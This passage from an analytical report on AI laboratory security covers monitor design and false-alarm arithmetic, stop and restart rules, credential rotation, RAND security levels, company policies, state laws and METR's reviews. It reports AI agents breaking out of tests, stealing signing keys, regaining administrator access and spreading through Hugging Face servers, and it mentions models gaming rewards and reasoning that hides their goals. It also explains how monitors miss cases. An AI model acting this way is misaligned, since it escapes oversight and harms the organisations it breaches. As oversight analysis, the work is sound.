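The laboratory could instead add a second detector of the same quality and alert staff only when both flag the same run. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chances multiply:

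- Both catch a real crossing 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 percent of the time.
- Both wrongly flag a harmless run 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025 percent of the time, or about once every four days.

| | One detector | Two independent detectors | Two detectors with some shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False alerts a day | 50 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2% | 78% | 15% |
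| Real crossings missed | 1 in 20 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

With two independent detectors, about 78 percent of alerts are real, so staff have good reason to take each one seriously. However, the laboratory misses roughly one crossing in ten instead of one in twenty. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if the alternative is a stream of alerts that nobody reads.

A laboratory can partly avoid that drawback by responding differently when one detector raises a flag and when both do. A flag from one detector could automatically end just the flagged run, which would waste about 50 harmless runs out of 10,000. Only flags from both would wake somebody up or halt a whole test.

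Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor alerts as critical, because criminals now pass access to others within seconds of getting in. A team can't do this if it gets 50 false alerts a day. Mandiant's other recommendation, to look at events together instead of reviewing alerts one by one, is more practical and works much like requiring alerts from two detectors.

Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company had been producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

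False alerts don't explain why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June, because the staff had already confirmed that the activity was real.

### Why independence is hard to achieve

The 78 percent figure holds only if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, which they rarely are. Some harmless runs look suspicious to any detector, particularly in a hacking test. If the second detector also flags even a tenth of the runs that the first wrongly flagged, as in the last column of the table, only 15 percent of alerts are real.

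Detectors share mistakes when they were trained on the same examples or rely on the same records. If a record leaves out an important event, every detector that relies on it will miss the event. Using different AI models as monitors helps somewhat. In an online discussion of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter writing for the team said they check every run several times with different monitors, including older models. But models from the same company probably share much of their training, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

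A better pairing uses two kinds of evidence. One detector could read what the agent writes and does while another measures network traffic. This also reduces dependence on a model's written reasoning, which research has shown does not always accurately reflect its goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

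A detector's performance is also hard to measure, because real crossings are rare and nobody knows about the ones it missed. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitoring of coding agents misses in ordinary use, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A real laboratory would therefore struggle to establish the 95 percent figure in the example. Staged attacks provide a partial measure, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on simulated attacks and on recordings of past incidents among its methods.

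### The new monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI now monitors its models in layers, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first layer inspects a model's internal activity at every token it produces. If something looks wrong, the system passes the case to more capable and more expensive automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft.

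This arrangement reserves the more compute-intensive checks for the few runs that seem to need them. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors, which is a noticeable burden for a laboratory short of chips.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all testing and reinforcement learning that involve tools, when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to everything those models do with tools.

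OpenAI estimated in hindsight that this system would have raised an alert more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This shows that the system can detect an incident its makers have studied. A new kind of incident would be a harder test, and someone would still have to act on the alert for it to help.

Anthropic has built a new classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, to monitor hacking tests as they run. It looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it automatically blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

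Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since paused the training environments it considers riskier for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them. In August, some of these environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

Blocking first seems the right choice for a single test, because a false alarm ends only one run. It suits a large shared system less well, since a mistaken shutdown there could interrupt hundreds of people's work. Anthropic has not published how often the classifier is wrong.

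### Who may stop a test

A laboratory should decide in advance who responds to an alarm and who can stop a run. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Responders paged about one of the most severe alerts can now end the experiment themselves.

It makes sense to let one person stop a test but to require several to restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of computing. Even large training runs can resume after an interruption, because developers save copies of the model along the way. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy.

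A mistaken restart can do much more harm, as OpenAI found when its agents got back onto the internet in July. After the 19 July shutdown, the company reviewed workloads one at a time and didn't automatically clear even the lower-risk hacking tests.

OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

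The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 19 July, a 30-minute limit would have paused the test more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets, and about five hours before OpenAI actually began to stop it. (The comparison is only an illustration, because that alert came from a general security tool and not from the monitors that the rule covers.)

Such a rule works only if severe alerts are usually real. With one detector from the example, the teams would face 50 false alerts a day and might have to pause work whenever they couldn't clear one in time. Using two independent detectors would reduce that to about one false alert every four days.

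People may also fail to respond when paged. OpenAI said in August that it was building a way to end tests automatically when this happens, and it eventually aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

Later that month OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of a model used in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

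After responders halt a model's output, programs that the agent started may keep running on other machines, and accounts it created still work. Responders also have to disconnect the affected systems, remove those accounts and rebuild any machine they can no longer trust.

### Replacing credentials

Responders should first cut off the compromised system, because an intruder who is still inside can read the replacement credentials. They then need a list of everything the system stored or could read, which they can produce much faster if they already have a map of its contents and access.

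The first keys to revoke are those that can create other credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its login tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found a copy of the material the earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. Deleting administrator accounts would have achieved little while the server still accepted that key, because the agents could create another valid login.

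Each replacement credential should also grant less access than the original where possible. Finally, somebody should try the old credential to confirm that it fails. A test lasting a few seconds would have shown that LiteLLM's leaked key still worked.

### Keeping evidence

Repairing a system can destroy the record of what happened to it, so responders should copy its storage before rebuilding. OpenAI copied the package server's storage on 5 July, before the rebuild wiped the agents' message board from the live server.

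Two weeks later, Hugging Face credentials linked OpenAI to the attack. They were among files that its responders had saved from an account the agents used on an outside storage service.

Laboratories also need records from long before an intrusion is detected. Mandiant considers the usual practice of keeping them for 90 days inadequate, since intrusions involving one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average. It recommends sending records to a central store immediately, so that they survive even if an intruder controls the machine that produced them. An organisation that can't show what an intruder took may have to assume and announce the worst, which for an AI laboratory could mean treating its weights as stolen.

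### Telling outsiders

A lab should notify the people who can still prevent harm before anyone else. These include the owners of any system the intruder reached, anyone whose credentials the intruder holds, and the maker of any software with a newly discovered flaw. In July, OpenAI contacted JFrog and Hugging Face within about a day of its discoveries, before it told the public.

A warning helps its recipient most when it gives exact details. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Neither company could easily have connected its findings to the other's from a general warning about suspicious activity.

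A fuller public account can come later, when investigators know more. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models. The framework is voluntary and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

METR wants outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents as well. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough investigation should establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A laboratory can reliably report which safeguards were active only if it records which monitors are running on each test, including tests where it has deliberately switched them off.

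## Judging whether a laboratory's protection is adequate

A laboratory may claim that it protects its model weights to SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. That claim could be true of the system that stores the weights but leave out the build server, the backup copies and the firm that tests the model. Before relying on it, a regulator, insurer or customer needs to know which attackers the laboratory planned for, which systems the claim covers, what evidence supports it and who checked that evidence.

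### Reading a security claim

An assessment starts with the attacker the laboratory assumes it will face, because its protections are judged against that attacker. A laboratory that claims only to be "secure against sophisticated attackers" can respond to any breach by saying the intruder was more sophisticated than the ones it had in mind. Anthropic's 2025 description of its ASL-3 protections is more useful because it lists attackers the protections aren't meant to stop, including states that specifically target the company.

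A laboratory's safety claim can cover less than it seems to. During the incidents at Irregular, for example, Anthropic could truthfully have called its own internal systems safe. An assessor can check what a claim covers by picking a supporting system, such as the door-badge system, and asking staff to show from its settings what it can log in to. If they need a week to find out, the laboratory probably has no up-to-date map of what its systems can log in to.

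A written policy is weak evidence because it shows only what the laboratory intends. A machine's settings are better evidence, and a staged attack is better still because it shows whether the settings work. All of this evidence goes out of date. Target, for example, passed its security certification about two months before thieves got into its network. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. A record of when the classifier was running might have revealed the gap, but rereading the policy would not have.

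When a laboratory says it found no sign of a breach, the assessor should ask how it searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search for incidents at Irregular missed one of the four.

The value of an outside review depends on whether the reviewer inspected the systems or only read the laboratory's own account of them, who paid the reviewer, and whether the laboratory could edit or block the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, including Claude. This review might catch errors in the argument, but it isn't independent.

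### How RAND built its levels

RAND's security levels give laboratories and assessors a shared way to describe attackers. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, with each class able to do everything the weaker ones can. Each security level corresponds to one class.

RAND then listed the 38 ways of reaching weights. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The nine categories are:

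- running unauthorised code;
- compromising existing credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping;
- physical access;
- the supply chain;
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion.

Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic defences. The published scores approximate the middle of the experts' opinions and are not exact averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

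Finally, RAND assigned each defence to a level, generally the lowest one whose attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against (a score above 1). RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to make sure each level had enough backup if one defence failed. Eight of the 38 methods are likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for the most capable attackers, so a laboratory that has worked only towards SL3 may never have planned for them.

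The scores apply to a single operation, and a laboratory may face many. If its defences stop 95 percent of operations of a certain kind and attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. A laboratory that says it can "probably" stop an attacker should also say how many attempts it expects.

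Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a laboratory guards its data centre to SL4 but vets its suppliers to SL2, a thief who comes in through a supplier faces only SL2 protection.

### What the benchmarks ask of supporting systems

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum. Many of the measures concern supporting systems:

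| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | An inventory of the software in use | SLSA level 3 for all software, and strict lists of permitted programs, especially in sandboxes | Only from the laboratory itself or an extremely reliable source |
| **Suppliers and hardware** | Suppliers about as secure as the laboratory | Source-code audits of all hardware used on devices | Only from the laboratory itself or an extremely reliable source |
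| **Connections to the weights** | A software interface that makes copying harder | Special hardware on all outside interfaces, and hardware limits on output | A completely isolated network, with strict limits on outside connections |
| **Testing** | An elite outside team with access to designs and code | Regular attempts to extract the laboratory's own weights | A search for flaws nobody has reported |
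| **Independent layers of security** | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The SL3 rule on suppliers may be the hardest for an ordinary company to meet. A refrigeration contractor that used a free antivirus program, as Target's did, would fail it. The laboratory would have to replace the contractor, help it improve its security, or arrange the work so that it needs no access.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or assurances about software at the most critical points. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping systems running. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the service that customers use. (RAND makes an exception to complete isolation for weights in production use, and it says more research is needed on how to protect those at SL5.)

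The benchmarks also require stricter checks at higher levels. Internal reviews are enough at SL1, but SL2 requires outside reviews, and at SL3 the outside team must also test what an insider could do. A laboratory that claims SL3 with only an internal review is therefore missing part of the benchmark. It may have a good reason, but it should be able to explain it.

Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued mostly about details at SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A claim to meet SL2 therefore has a fairly settled meaning, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether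 the same laboratory meets SL4.

### The SL5 Task Force

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 could not yet be achieved and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It says a core team of engineers and strategists leads about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from leading laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. A separate group of security executives advises on direction.

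The task force's main product so far is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which it published in March 2026 and updated in June. The draft has 43 controls in ten families and adapts NIST SP 800-53, a general US catalogue of security controls, to AI laboratories. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare, whereas a laboratory can change a network rule in an afternoon.

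The draft also covers more than RAND's study. Besides weights, it addresses the research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, as well as misaligned or compromised AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the laboratory. The draft is therefore more useful than RAND's levels alone to a laboratory that wants to contain its own agents.

According to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading laboratories. These could produce the first good evidence of how much such a site slows down work, which was one of the main disputes among RAND's experts. The laboratories know what is practical, but their involvement has a drawback because they would have to pay for whatever the standard requires. For now, a laboratory can use the draft to plan a building but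 not to prove that it has reached SL5.

### What the companies have committed to

The largest developers publish policies on which protections they will adopt as their models become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that securing model weights is a common component. But companies revise these policies often, and the comparison uses a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced, so the table below gives each document's date. Before relying on the 2025 framework documents listed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, an assessor should look for newer versions.

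| Company and documents | Assumed attacker | Insiders | Vendors and test environments | Own agents as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** ASL-3 protections (2025), statements from August 2026 | Mainly criminal groups and corporate spies, not states that specifically target it | Covered, except those who can get access to systems that process weights | Outside testers of unreleased models must use sandboxes that have no internet access by default | Yes |
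| **OpenAI:** Preparedness Framework 2 (2025), measures since July 2026 | No RAND level; protection increases with the model's abilities | Access limited according to need | High-risk work isolated from the internet; testers' requests for access under review | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind:** Frontier Safety Framework 3 (2025) | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Covered where SL3 or SL4 applies | Covered through RAND's levels | Yes, if a model might undermine human control |
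| **Meta:** Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Hackers in general, with no RAND level | For the most dangerous models, access limited to a small group of experts | No detailed rules | Not as a separate threat |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest of the four to check because it uses RAND's levels, so an assessor can compare the company's security with a published list. Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers it leaves out. The newest entries mostly concern test environments and agents, and the companies added them after failures. Meta's 2025 document looks dated on this point because Meta later confirmed that one of its own models had gone beyond its permitted limits during a test.

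A commitment also has to last through revisions of the company's policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who argued that the third version of Anthropic's policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document, which he said had no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

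Amodei has a point that a fixed rule can become useless as the technology changes. But if a laboratory may loosen a rule when it becomes expensive, an assessor should treat the rule as a plan rather than a guarantee. Internal use also matters a great deal for supporting systems. OpenAI's agents first got out through the package server during training, before any customer had used the main model involved.

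### What the law requires

Legal duties limit how far a company can loosen its own rules. Most require the company to describe its security and report serious failures, but largely let it choose its protections.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security part applies to the most capable models. Signatories must state which attackers their security is designed to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures that meet this goal. The measures include keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, checking the backgrounds of people who might gain access to the weights, and using sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration, within five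 days of learning about it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta declined in 2025. METR (2025) drew up a model framework based partly on the code and on California's law, and notes that under the code signatories are expected to go beyond current best practice. That standard is demanding on paper, but the field changes every few months, so people can argue about what it means.

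California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. It forbids them from making materially false statements about how they follow the framework, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. However, a theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, so the law doesn't require developers to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

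New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline should help people outside the laboratory who are at risk, but OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers.

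Illinois has the strongest requirements for checking compliance. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An audit can establish whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework, but if those commitments include little about build servers or outside testers, the company could pass with weak protection in both areas.

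### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public test of a laboratory's safety case so far concerns Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, which covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It then argues that its safeguards, including weight security, sandboxes and monitoring, would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. It calls this only "somewhat likely" for a model with severe hidden misalignment.

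In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

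A "low" risk rating is only mildly good news about Anthropic's protection. If the risk is low because the models can't do much, it will rise as they improve, even if every safeguard works as well as before. An assessor should therefore ask what keeps the risk low and how long that will last, since limited ability may last only until the next generation of models, while good containment could protect a laboratory through several.

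Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the written case without inspecting the systems. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it didn't include. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not alter the review's conclusions. The chapter deals with Anthropic's own models, so the review does not assess how well the company would resist a foreign intelligence service.

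### Secrecy and outside review

Laboratories can reasonably withhold some security details, because a complete map of which systems can reach the weights would be very useful to a thief. RAND accepts that companies hold information they can't responsibly share, and under its SL4 benchmark they should designate which details of how they protect their weights are sensitive.

Companies may also withhold information for commercial reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone worried about a race between developers might welcome this, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. SB 53 lets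 companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets as well as security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can.

Critics reply that outsiders have little reason to believe a claim they can't check. Ordinary breaches support their point. Okta and Microsoft both had to correct their first public accounts of their 2023 breaches, which could have been wrong without either company lying. RAND also warns that one security team's unusual view of the danger could affect many people outside the company.

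Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside groups could usefully verify companies' claims, but that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. If reviewers can offer only a private judgement, other researchers can't learn from it or develop standards.

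Her objection seems stronger for alignment than for much of ordinary security. Nobody has a reliable test for a model's hidden aims, but a reviewer can find out in a few minutes whether a contractor's login requires a second proof of identity. If the company allows it, an outsider can also check fairly easily which systems can reach the weights, how many accounts have standing access and whether a sandbox can reach the internet.

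Confidential review lets a few outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Early in 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version in March. For its pilot study of four companies that spring, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases noted in the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

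Such a statement doesn't reveal the evidence, but it stops a company from deleting an awkward fact and presenting the rest as complete. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in the November review. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Reviewers with access to a company's systems can find weaknesses that the company missed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new weaknesses when it stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring.

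Anthropic has since given outsiders much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and office space. It has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. (These six accounts are themselves a new route into the company's systems, so they belong on its map too.)

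Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself discloses that it works in a shared building with some employees of AI companies and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees; an accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

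The objection about authority is the most serious, because a laboratory can dismiss its outside reviewers after a critical report, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The objection about independence is harder to act on at the moment, since few people understand these systems well and many of them know each other. METR called Anthropic's report inadequate, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, though outsiders can't tell whether it softened other criticisms.

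An audit required by law would fix part of this problem, because the company couldn't cancel it. The Illinois audits will begin in 2028, and their value will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors, how much they may inspect and what they can publish. Until then, a laboratory could publish which attackers it plans for, which systems its claims cover, when outsiders last tested its security and how long its staff took to notice them. None of this would tell a thief how to get in, and it would let an assessor compare one year with the next.
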